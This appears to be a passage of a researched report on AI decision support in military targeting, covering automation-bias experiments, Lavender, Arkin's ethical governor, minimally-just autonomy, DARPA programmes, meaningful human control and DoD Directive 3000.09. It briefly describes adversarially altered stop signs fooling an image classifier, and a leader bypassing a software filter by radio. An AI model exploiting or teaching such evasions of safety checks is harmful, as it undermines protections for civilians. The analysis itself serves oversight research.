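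Australian experiments found no such influence when people could rely on their own eyes. In 2024, researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra asked participants to decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that analyses images. The AI made no detectable difference, for better or worse. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* reports that the scenes were fairly simple and participants trusted what they saw. The Australian Army Research Centre warns against concluding that the AI would have no effect in real battles.

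The two results are consistent if people rely on software mainly when they are unsure. A sergeant who sees an armed man fifty metres away may barely glance at her tablet. She is more likely to defer to the software when the target is a blurred heat image on a drone screen, but that is also when she is least able to check its answer.

### Experiments on moral choices

Deciding how much civilian harm to accept often has no right answer, unlike identifying a vehicle. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino et al., 2025) tested whether AI can influence such decisions. Cadets playing drone operators decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk to civilians. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling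 less responsible when they worked with either AI. Feeling responsible can give a leader a reason to check a recommendation, so even a conservative AI might make leaders less likely to check.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 American military cadets, with an average age of 19, who worked in a simulated command centre for three months. A robot adviser helped 41 of them with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets, and a human adviser helped the other 21. The cadets then had to choose, in an imaginary war, among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would kill about six million people, and sacrificing all the civilians would kill about four million.

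The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets, or 48%, changed their choice, and the share was almost identical for the robot and human advisers. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 changed their choice again. Just over half of the 30 ended with their original choice. Across the whole group, about a third ended with a choice that protected civilians more than their original one.

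The second change could mean that cadets returned to their own values once the adviser supported them, or that they followed whichever advice came last. The study cannot separate these explanations because every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order. The robot and human groups were also too small to rule out modest differences between them. The experiment suggests that advice can change how future officers weigh soldiers against civilians, even after months of working with the adviser, although a choice involving millions of deaths is very different from a lieutenant's decision about one house.

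### Lavender and the twenty-second approvals

The best-known field case is Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to help identify suspected fighters. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and Local Call, described intelligence personnel who approved its recommendations after about twenty seconds and treated its output like a human analyst's work. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, notes that his report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Serving officers may only be able to discuss such a programme anonymously, but their anonymity prevents outsiders from checking how much each of them saw.

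The Israeli army acknowledged that Lavender existed but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it" and dismissed the report's figures as "baseless in fact". Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, also think the account of decisions made in seconds was probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required under their own rules of engagement.

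The number of targets, the error rate and the review time are all disputed. If 37,000 people were on the list and 10% of the identifications were wrong, 3,700 people were on it by mistake, or 370 if the error rate was 1%. One person could review the whole list in about 206 hours at twenty seconds per target, but would need more than 2,000 hours at 200 seconds. A force that wants real checks on a list of that length therefore has to commit enough people or time to do them.

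Both sides agree that people used a computer system to help identify suspected fighters and that people had a formal role in approving attacks. The Cove concludes that the army's checks were either inadequate for the pace or too poorly documented for outsiders to confirm. Public evidence does not show which of these is true, or how many strikes a longer review would have stopped.

It is also unclear whether Lavender is a case of automation bias, which would mean that analysts accepted the computer's answer despite having ample time and contrary evidence. If commanders set a low standard of certainty and allow twenty seconds per target, an analyst who approves quickly is following policy. Training her to be more sceptical would achieve little unless her commanders also changed the standard.

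Lavender's users worked through a list prepared from central intelligence, while a lieutenant cut off from higher command chooses among a few targets near her own soldiers. She would face a similar problem if she were ordered to approve any target above a certain score within seconds.

### Which refusals disappear

Dalrymple warns that AI removes subordinates who could refuse an unethical order. The strength of this argument depends on whose work the software takes over. Before a strike, an intelligence analyst might object that a building is a school, a planner might decline to propose the attack, a commander might reject it, and the gun crew might refuse to fire. If software replaces the analyst and the planner, the commander and the crew can still refuse. The argument is strongest for autonomous weapons, which could replace them as well.

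Large headquarters probably lose more potential objectors to decision support than small units do. When the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do its targeting work with far fewer people, it also reduced the number who might have objected. A company commander never had such a large staff. If jamming cuts her off from the battalion's lawyer, she won't hear the lawyer's objections whether or not she has software.

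The people still involved in a decision to fire need enough information to recognise a reason to refuse. A gun crew that receives only coordinates cannot object to what is there. This was true of artillery long before AI, but software can create the same problem for the commander. If she sees a symbol marked "mortar" instead of the drone video, she may never notice washing on a line behind it, which could mean civilians are nearby.

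Software may also make people less willing to refuse. The cadets in Salatino's experiment felt less responsible when an AI advised them. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports an experiment on sharing money in which people who chose to involve an AI gave significantly less to the other person. Generous people were more likely to involve the AI, so the result was not simply due to selfish people seeking its help. The researchers suggest that the AI made a selfish choice morally easier. A leader could similarly use a recommendation to excuse a strike, although that decision is very different from sharing money.

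Tossell and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring. About half of their cadets kept their choice after the first recommendation, and many explained that soldiers had accepted the risks of war while civilians had not. One wrote that the robot "is a computer program and does not know moral correctness". Fewer than one in ten explanations at either stage amounted to following orders.

Rejecting a recommendation is probably easier than refusing an order, because software has no rank and cannot punish anyone. But if the software keeps a record, a lieutenant knows she will have to explain herself if she ignores a warning and then loses soldiers, so she may decide that following the advice is safer for her career. Armed forces that want leaders to remain free to reject advice would therefore have to protect those who do so for good reasons, even when the software turns out to be right.

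### Remedies and their results

Requiring a person to approve every strike offers little protection if the screen's design encourages her to agree. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita made this point in a 2024 study of automation bias, cited in War on the Rocks, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research institute. A screen might, for example, preselect the top recommendation, let the user approve it with one tap, and require written reasons only if she rejects it. Polished writing can have a similar effect. An officer has more trouble finding the weak assumption in a plan she did not build, and a fluent argument may make it even harder to spot.

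A common proposal is to show a confidence score with each recommendation. A score of 0.94 should mean that about 94 of every 100 recommendations with that score are correct. Even then, the score may cover only whether an object is a mortar, not whether an attack would be lawful. The score also has to fall as the data get older. If it stays at 0.94 after the link fails, it will mislead the leader when she most needs a warning.

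In the aircraft experiments, Horowitz, Kahn and their colleagues tried a verbal version of this remedy by describing some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training. The cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from the advisers described as tested and 4.6% from the others. The advice was right or wrong at random under either label, so the label could not help anyone choose better, although Kahn and colleagues regard the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The result shows that cadets respond to a claim about testing, which is useful if the claim is true but dangerous if it is false.

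Support for having software explain its advice is mixed. In a 2021 paper on the Air University list, Captain Nathanial Catt recommends software that subordinates can question about its conclusions, so that they can apply their own expertise before taking lethal action. The heat map in HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer's fishing-boat example is one kind of explanation. However, Romeo and Conti write in a 2025 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. They favour designs that make users verify the output themselves. A link to the original drone image, with the time it was taken, may therefore be more useful to a platoon leader than a paragraph of reasons.

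An accurate explanation of moral advice can still present only one side. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values at the same time, so that a leader sees the case for her soldiers beside the case for the civilians. Their experiment presented the two cases in sequence, so it did not test whether showing them together would help.

Cognitive forcing functions are steps, such as a forced delay, that make people think before they accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such steps reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals, which is very different from making military decisions. Holbrook and colleagues suggest similar steps for decisions about force, such as a period of thought before the advice appears, or advice that appears only on request.

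Asking people to commit to their own answer first is not enough to stop them from deferring to a machine. Participants in Holbrook's experiments did that in every round, and most still gave way when the robot disagreed. The experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show whether the step helped at all. The step also takes time. A thirty-second pause is worthwhile before a planned attack on a house, but it could kill soldiers under mortar fire. Giving advice only on request avoids some of that delay, because a leader who is already sure can act without it.

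The most familiar remedy is a second reviewer. The Cove proposes that a second person approve any AI-recommended strike above a set level of expected civilian harm, within a time limit the unit sets beforehand, but it reports no trial. The likely benefit depends on how independently the two people judge. If each misses 40% of the software's mistakes, both will miss only 16% when they work independently, but may miss nearly 40% when they look at the same screen and share the same assumptions. A cut-off captain could keep the two judgements more separate by asking her second-in-command to study the drone video before seeing the recommendation.

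The second person can also be wrong. The cadets in the aircraft experiment were about as likely to change their answer on a human analyst's advice as on the AI's, and both were equally random. A tired lieutenant's confident agreement could therefore make a captain more certain of a mistake.

*Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, proposes mandatory human checks at set thresholds, outputs that users can inspect, and decision logs that others can audit. It reports no experiment on whether these measures improve decisions. A log cannot undo a strike, but it could help a unit notice that its leaders approve nearly everything. Researchers interviewed in *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, suggest that interfaces should make it harder for users to shift responsibility to the machine. For instance, a tablet might require the captain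 to enter the number of civilians she expects to harm before she can approve a strike. She would then have to make that estimate herself, but nobody has yet shown that this would improve her judgement.

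## Ethical rules built into the machine

Delays, second reviewers and better screens all rely on the leader to notice a bad recommendation. Some researchers want to build some of the restraint into the software, so that it withholds certain attacks no matter how tired or rushed the leader is.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed a well-known early design, the ethical governor, in the late 2000s with U.S. Army funding. He named it after the mechanical governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. He intended it for armed robots, but a similar program could screen the attacks that decision support software proposes to a captain.

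The governor receives a proposed attack, the sensors' identification of the target with a level of certainty, and a set of written rules. Rules from the law of war apply to every mission, and operators add the rules of engagement for the current one. The program first checks the prohibitions, one of which forbids attacking a target close to a cultural landmark, and blocks the attack if any applies. Otherwise, it looks for a rule that requires the attack, and does not permit the attack without one. It then searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would do the least harm to others, and checks that harm against a table. Finally, it either permits the attack with a particular weapon from a particular point, or blocks it and displays a message giving the reason.

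Arkin's team tested the governor in simulations. In one, a drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

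The simulation's data already identified the site as a cemetery, whereas a real drone would have to recognise it. Arkin's team assumed that sensors would eventually identify targets accurately enough. The values in their table were also invented. The table graded military necessity from 1 to 5, allowing only low collateral damage at grade 2 and even high damage at grade 5. Somebody has to assign the grade and decide how much harm it permits, so the table still depends on the value judgement that makes proportionality hard to reduce to a formula. The design also used intelligence from a military network, and a cut-off company would lose access to that network.

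### Minimally-just autonomy

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argue for a much simpler filter than Arkin's governor. They regard the governor as the most advanced prototype of a machine that reasons about everything it may ethically do, but warn that such complex reasoning could introduce fatal errors. Their alternative, minimally-just autonomy, only has to recognise a few things that no weapon should hit.

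The filter checks strikes that people have already ordered and never chooses a target itself. It compares the weapon's view of the target area with a fixed list of protected symbols (such as the red cross), protected locations, signs of surrender, and people too wounded or sick to fight. If one of these appears unexpectedly, the weapon aborts the strike and records why. The incidents Galliott and Scholz want to prevent include a missile striking a Red Cross facility and a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crossed.

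The word "unexpectedly" deals with one form of cheating. An enemy might paint a red cross on an ammunition store, but if the people planning the strike have discovered the trick, they can program the weapon to expect the symbol. A captain cut off from higher command would not receive that correction and would have to rely on what her own unit had seen.

Some items on the list are much harder to recognise than others. An emblem is designed to be easy to see, but Wood (2025) reports critics' objection that autonomous weapons cannot detect the subtle cues of an attempt to surrender, or tell an unconscious soldier from an active one. With decision support, the captain can also look for herself, though she may have only the same blurred drone video as the system.

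A filter limited to emblems and known sites can also miss ordinary civilians. Nalin and Tripodi (2023), in *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process*, imagine a loitering munition that continues towards a radar station as a family drives past. The car has no emblem, so the filter would not stop the attack. Developers could add cars to the list, but fighters use ordinary cars too, so the once simple rule would require a difficult judgement about who is inside.

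Enemies could also try to fool the image recognition. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which altered stop signs fooled an image classifier every time. Other researchers found that software that first located the sign in the whole scene read the same signs correctly every time. Galliott and Scholz conclude that a universal trick is hard to imagine under real conditions, but they ask for more research. They want developers to share code and images so that others can find weaknesses, but this would also help enemies find them.

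The proposed short list should need much less computing power than broad moral reasoning, which makes it better suited to disconnected units. Galliott and Scholz point out that the computer needed for broad moral reasoning may be too large or expensive for a weapon that has to keep working when communications fail. The Cove calls the proposal an "ethical floor" and reports that Australia has not yet turned it into published doctrine.

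### What "conservative" would mean in code

Air University's summary does not define the "conservative ethical frameworks" that Dalrymple recommends, but a programmer could reasonably turn the phrase into settings such as these:

- treat a person or vehicle as civilian unless the evidence that it is military passes a high threshold;
- use the highest plausible civilian count, and assume the civilians are still there if the count is old;
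- list options that avoid an attack first, followed by the smallest weapon that would work;
- propose no attack if essential information is missing.

These settings would change the captain's earlier estimate of 0.9 to 2.4 deaths at the farm compound. A conservative program would assume that all eight civilians were there and, for the same weapon, show 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 deaths, even though nothing new had happened at the farm. If the screen displayed only the higher number, she might mistake a safety margin for evidence that more people were in danger.

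The threshold for blocking an attack also depends on a choice about values. Let *P* be the chance that a target is protected, and suppose that wrongly striking it is *R* times as bad as wrongly holding fire. Blocking does less expected harm when

*P* × *R* > 1 − *P*, which is the same as *P* > 1 / (1 + *R*).

If *R* is 19, the program should block any target with more than a 5% chance of being protected. If *R* is 99, the limit falls to 1%. Holding fire against a parked lorry may do no harm, while holding fire against a mortar may get soldiers killed, so one value of *R* cannot suit both. A developer who sets it high for every target reduces the risk to civilians but increases the risk to the platoon.

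### In the Moment

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried another approach for decisions that a list of prohibitions cannot settle. It launched the In the Moment programme to study difficult decisions where people disagree about the right answer (DARPA, 2022). Because developers have no agreed answer to score the software against, the programme measures how closely the software's choices match those of a trusted human. The first phase dealt with triage, or deciding which casualties to treat first, in small military units with few resources.

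*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes software of this kind. The software receives a written account of the situation, the patients' injuries and vital signs, the available supplies, the possible choices and a decision style to imitate. It prompts a language model to choose as a person with that style would, and the model returns a choice with its reasons. In one example, a car has injured a thief and someone who tried to stop the theft. The thief's injuries are worse, so the unadjusted model chooses to treat the thief first. When set to give weight to moral desert, the model chooses to treat the other person first.

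Across four language models, the unadjusted versions matched the requested style about 50% of the time, and instructions raised this to between 66% and 75%. The test includes both a high and a low version of each attribute, so a model that responded the same way to both would get one right, which probably explains the 50%. A model with seven billion weights reached 75%, about the same as one with 32 billion, which suggests that the method could work on a small offline computer. But some of the scores may be based on only about a dozen decisions.

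Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a version in which a language model scores each option on the human attributes and a separate statistical model turns the scores into a recommendation. Kitware, which developed the software, reports that this version earned higher trust ratings than unadjusted systems.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, the programme's evaluators, McVay, de Visser and colleagues, measured the decision styles of 64 American military medical personnel. They then showed the participants choices made by software that matched their styles to different degrees. Closer matches earned more trust, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so matching accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to delegate to either matched or unadjusted software, they chose the matched version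 85% of the time, though they could have preferred it without trusting either version very much.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trials with DARPA's tools in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, medics reviewed decisions they thought another medic had made and chose whether to delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the decisions were made by AI. Dstl had not published the findings when it described the trials in March 2026. Kitware reports that the American programme has since moved on to cybersecurity, where DARPA wants people to delegate 85% of decisions, up from 60% in the first phase.

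Trust is a questionable measure of success here. Among other attributes, McVay and colleagues measured how strongly a medic favours members of her own unit and patients who were not to blame for the situation. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which medics treat the wounded. Software that copied a medic's strong preference for comrades might win her trust, but the law forbids her to act on that preference, so the software would still need fixed prohibitions.

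The software's usefulness to a cut-off captain also depends on whose style it copies. If it copies hers, it will tend to agree with her, which makes it a poor second opinion. If it copies her battalion commander's, it might help her apply his intent to cases his order did not foresee, by suggesting how he would balance risk to her soldiers against risk to civilians. But none of these trials involved ordering an attack, and a commander's choices about casualties in a simulation may be a poor guide to what he would accept in a strike.

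### ASIMOV

DARPA's other programme, ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), aims to measure autonomous systems and does not itself restrain them. DARPA's *ASIMOV* describes measuring how ethically difficult a task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. Attacking a radar in an empty desert, for instance, should score as easier than attacking the same radar beside a busy road. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* compares the intended result to technology readiness levels, a widely used scale for how mature a technology is.

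By December 2024, DARPA had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). One went to academics at Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales to develop a framework for measuring ethical readiness (ASU News, 2025). In May 2025, the simulation company Duality AI announced that it was joining two of the teams (Duality AI, 2025). The programme is planned to last 24 months, but no benchmark scores appear to be public as of October 2026.

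If the benchmarks work, they could help a battalion commander decide before an operation which tools to issue and for which tasks. The benchmarks would have to test the version that runs without a network, using old data.

### A veto in numbers

These invented figures illustrate how a veto works. Software proposes 500 targets, 10 of them (2%) protected. A filter catches 95% of the protected targets and wrongly blocks 10% of the lawful ones.

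| | Blocked, on average | Allowed, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Lawful | 49 | 441 | 490 |
| Total | 58.5 | 441.5 | 500 |

The filter will usually stop 9 or 10 of the 10 protected targets. If its mistakes are independent, it has about a 60% chance of catching all ten. It reduces the share of proposals that involve protected targets from one in 50 to about one in 880, a large improvement for the people in those hospitals and schools.

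However, about five out of every six blocks are wrong, and a leader who notices this may learn to dismiss the filter even when it is right. In a town where 20% of the targets were protected, the same filter would stop 95 protected targets and wrongly block 40 lawful ones, so about 70% of its blocks would be right. But it would also miss five protected targets, so the leader would have more reason to trust a block and less reason to trust an approval.

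The harm from the 49 wrong blocks depends on which targets were blocked. A headquarters could spend five minutes rechecking each blocked target and finish in about five hours, or sooner if several people shared the work. If most of the targets were warehouses, the delay would do little harm. The captain whose platoon is under fire has much less time. If the enemy mortar fires six rounds a minute, it can fire another thirty during a five-minute check. She may be able to use smoke or move her soldiers in the meantime, but if they are pinned down, a wrong block could get some of them killed.

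### Overriding a block offline

The captain can get around a filter in a decision support system by radioing her own mortar section. Only a filter inside the weapon can physically prevent the shot. According to Communications of the ACM, Arkin's design included a negative override, which lets a person stop an attack that the machine would allow. There is little reason to restrict such an override, but letting a person release an attack that the software has blocked is much more dangerous.

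The argument for a block that leaders cannot override is that a frightened or angry leader is most likely to override it when she most needs restraint. But an isolated unit's filter will make more mistakes as its data get older. A clinic that opened after the link failed will not be on its list of protected sites, and a school that has since become an enemy command post will still be on it. A hospital can also lose its protection if the enemy uses it to attack, normally only after a warning has gone unheeded, and a fixed list cannot show whether that has happened.

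One compromise would treat prohibitions and safety margins differently. The captain could override a margin, such as the assumption that all eight civilians are still at the farm, if she had recent evidence that they had left. To lift a block based on a red cross or a raised white flag, she and her second-in-command would both have to look at the original image and agree that the software had misread it. Similarly, Arkin's team proposed requiring two people's permission to change the stored law-of-war rules. For a cut-off company, both people would have to be on the spot, because requiring the battalion's approval would keep the block in place until the link returned.

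An override would only remove the software's objection. The law and the limit on civilian harm in the captain's orders would still apply.

### Whether a floor is enough

Fixed rules arguably handle only the easier part of the problem. Nalin and Tripodi argue that systems programmed with a fixed idea of right and wrong reach their limit when a situation has no fixed right answer. The captain may see no hospital or white flag, only a mortar hitting her platoon, with perhaps two civilians in the next room. A list of prohibitions does not settle whether she should fire. Learning from human decisions, as In the Moment does, can produce an answer, but Nalin and Tripodi warn that machines that learn this way may also absorb people's mistakes.

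Even so, a floor could stop many strikes like those on hospitals that the small laptop models approved in the *WARBENCH* tests, without needing a theory of proportionality. The minimal version can only stop attacks, so a protected site that it misses is in no more danger than it would be without the filter, provided the people involved still check as carefully as before.

That condition may not hold, because a leader who knows that a filter has examined a target may take the absence of a warning as approval and skip her own check. In the illustration, the filter lets through about 441 targets without weighing the civilian harm from attacking any of them. A message such as "no protected object recognised" would describe that result more accurately than a green tick.

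## Human control as a standard for designing and authorising the team

A captain who approves a strike because a filter raised no warning is formally in charge, but she may have added very little to the decision. The stricter standard of meaningful human control requires that a person be able to understand, direct and answer for a system's use of force. The phrase spread through the debate on autonomous weapons, and in 2015 more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues point out that the standard also matters for decision support, because software that labels a contact hostile may lead someone further down the chain to attack it.

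### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the idea more precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by setting two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, the system's acts must be traceable to at least one person who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

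One way to test tracking is to change a relevant fact and see whether the recommendation changes. Suppose the captain's software recommends a strike on the farm compound, and her drone then films a child at a window. A system that tracks her reasons for sparing civilians should raise its civilian estimate or at least flag the image. But it cannot respond to facts it has not received, such as the trapped battalion's escape by another road.

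The captain easily meets half of the tracing condition, since she knows she will have to answer for the strike. She may fail the other half, because she no longer understands what her device can do if it has switched from a cloud model to a much weaker local one without a clear signal. Only one suitable person has to meet the condition, so the officer who approved the tool or the engineer who set its thresholds might meet it instead. But neither has seen the farm. Both conditions have to hold because otherwise a strike could be fully traceable to people who had no way of responding to what was there.

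Neither condition requires a person to approve each act as it happens. A weapon that carries out a narrow, well-understood instruction while out of radio contact might satisfy both, whereas hurried, nominal approval may satisfy neither. A weakness of the account is that it sets no threshold for how much a person has to understand. A captain does not need to know how a language model stores its weights, but she does need to know what the tool's estimate leaves out, such as anything that has happened since the link failed.

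### Designs for dividing moral decisions

Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO turn the standard into designs for human-machine teams. They call any decision that affects human values, such as life, safety or privacy, a moral decision. People must make all moral decisions, though a machine may carry them out. They also need enough time and information to decide. Without these, they end up in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for faults in a system they never really controlled.

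The boundary between carrying out a decision and making one is blurred. A guided torpedo carries out a decision its crew made at launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a particular kind of ship has slightly more room for interpretation, and an uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has much more. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that placing a system on this spectrum takes expert judgement.

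People can exercise control before a moral problem arises (prior control) or while it is happening (realtime control). Prior control leaves time to think but relies on a forecast. A leader exercising realtime control can use current facts but may have only seconds to do so. Van Diggelen and colleagues favour settling as much as possible in advance and keeping realtime control for late adjustments. Their ten "team design patterns" combine the two in different ways. The table merges two closely related patterns, and its last column is an inference from when each pattern needs a person.

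| Design | When a person decides | Contact needed during the mission |
|---|---|---|
| A machine does a task with no moral content, such as walking over rough ground | Never | None |
| A person makes the moral decision alone | At the time | None, if that person is on the spot |
| A person and a machine work on the moral decision together | At the time | Between that person and the software |
| A person watches the machine and takes over if a moral issue arises | At the time | Continuous |
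| A person settles the moral question and the machine follows the instruction | Before the mission | None |
| Several people settle it in turn | Before the mission | None |
| People settle it in advance, and one of them confirms at the last moment | Both | At the moment of confirmation |
| The machine recognises a moral issue and hands it to a person | At the time | Whenever an issue arises |
| The machine decides, using a built-in model of morality | When people build the model | None |

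The third design is decision support. Van Diggelen and colleagues give as examples software that analyses courses of action, predicts risks or estimates collateral damage. This design requires contact between the software and whoever makes the decision. A captain with the software on her own laptop can therefore keep using it after she loses contact with the battalion, though with older data. If a lawyer at battalion headquarters makes the decision, the design fails as soon as the link does. A captain supervising a drone three kilometres away also depends on a radio link, which a jammer can break even while her laptop works.

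Designs that rely on prior control suit disconnected operations best. In one example, a person decides before a surveillance flight that the drone may not fly low over civilians, and the drone obeys that rule throughout. A conditional authority in a battalion order works similarly. The battalion commander sets the civilian harm that a cut-off captain may accept, the captain chooses where her drones may search, and a sergeant enters the boundaries. None of them has to be in contact later. However, the drone still has to recognise civilians, and no instruction covers a situation that nobody foresaw.

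Two of the designs need a fallback for a lost link. If the person who must confirm a strike cannot be reached, the machine needs an instruction to hold fire, return or wait. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point addresses what should happen when conditions improve. Its rule is that a system whose evidence has degraded should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Suppose the captain's software stops recommending strikes on the compound once its civilian count is more than an hour old. If contact then returns for two minutes, the software should not resume its recommendations unless it received a newer count in that time.

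A machine with its own model of morality needs no contact at all, but van Diggelen and colleagues say the technology is at an early stage. Some critics think it is incompatible with human control because the machine makes the moral decision. The reply is that if every value in the model came from people, they would still control its decisions indirectly. For very capable machines in complex situations, such a model may be the only workable form of prior control. DARPA's software that imitates a trusted person's choices is similar and has the same difficulty with cases unlike those it learned from.

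A commander can also restrict a system to certain places. The naval gun system Goalkeeper may fire by itself at fast incoming missiles in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. A battalion could authorise a targeting tool for open fields and forbid it in villages. The captain can apply that rule using a map, without radio contact.

The researchers put eight soldiers in a virtual-reality mission with robot dogs, set after an explosion in a block of flats, to explore what soldiers want from such teams. The robots were unarmed, and some scenes involved a lost network connection. Participants valued control but did not want the extra workload of approving many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. The researchers saw the complaint about workload as a reason to invest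 in prior control. The exercise had only eight participants and did not compare the designs, so it can suggest requirements but cannot show which design keeps people in control.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive. Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

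The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains human judgment here as broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A captain who chooses the target, the area and the time, and then loses contact with the weapon, may therefore have exercised enough judgment. The weapon has to complete its attack within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. If the operator's link is also jammed, it must end the attack.

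Developers must test these weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment. People who authorise or operate the weapons, including junior leaders, must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

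Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt, as are certain supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against objects such as missiles. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, so the review may have restrained very little in its first six years.

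Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, regards the new definition of "specific target group" as the most significant clarification in the 2023 text. He explains in *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023) that the group can be a particular formation of tanks, for example, but not every tank of a given model. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) describes a case in which a brigade launches drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The definition leaves unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one or whether the operator's selection has lapsed.

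The Department of Defense's 2012 directive explicitly prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and attacking new targets if their communications link degraded or failed. If a lieutenant sent an armed drone against a mortar and the link then failed, the drone could still attack the mortar but could not select a truck beside it as a new target. The 2023 directive omits this rule, and Scharre does not list its removal among the main changes.

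The definitions preserve much of the protection. A drone that selected the truck on its own would be acting as an autonomous weapon, and a weapon with such a mode generally needs senior approval. Senior commanders must also make sure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in this way without that approval. A captain therefore may not switch on an autonomous attack mode simply because jamming has cut her off. But one plain sentence about lost links would serve her and the drone's designers better than a rule they have to infer from several paragraphs.

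The 2023 revision also loosened some language, replacing the requirement for measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected with one for "sufficient confidence" that they would. Human Rights Watch adds that the revised definition of an unintended engagement seems to cover only attacks on the wrong target. That reading looks too narrow, because the full definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage. A weapon that hit the right mortar but killed far too many people in the farmhouse would still count as a failure.

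### Whether the directive covers decision support

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which probably leaves out a planning assistant on a captain's laptop. But its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that use software to identify possible targets, point them out to an operator or rank selected targets. The directive therefore covers targeting software built into an armed drone, but may not cover a separate program that sends the same ranked list to the same captain, even though it could influence her just as much.

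The boundary is harder to draw for programs that plan and carry out several steps. According to Just Security, it is unclear where they belong in the Pentagon's categories. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon extended that approach to tools that only recommend targets, the captain's software would have to meet the directive's standards for testing, training and controls. It would probably still avoid senior review, because she would select the target. Updates would be slower, since changes to a covered system can require new tests. The brigade from the 82nd Airborne already waited weeks for some approvals.

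Other American rules do cover decision support, but they are less strict. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles require its personnel to use appropriate judgment and care with AI of any kind, and a 2021 memo added six tenets on topics such as oversight and monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some meant to improve tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment.

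Ten projects out of more than 300 cannot show how common these gaps are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, monitoring matters a great deal for a tool that must run offline, because developers may not hear about its mistakes until a unit reconnects. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, noted that the tenets are only a memo, not a department instruction. The office that teaches them had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

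### The revision ordered in 2026

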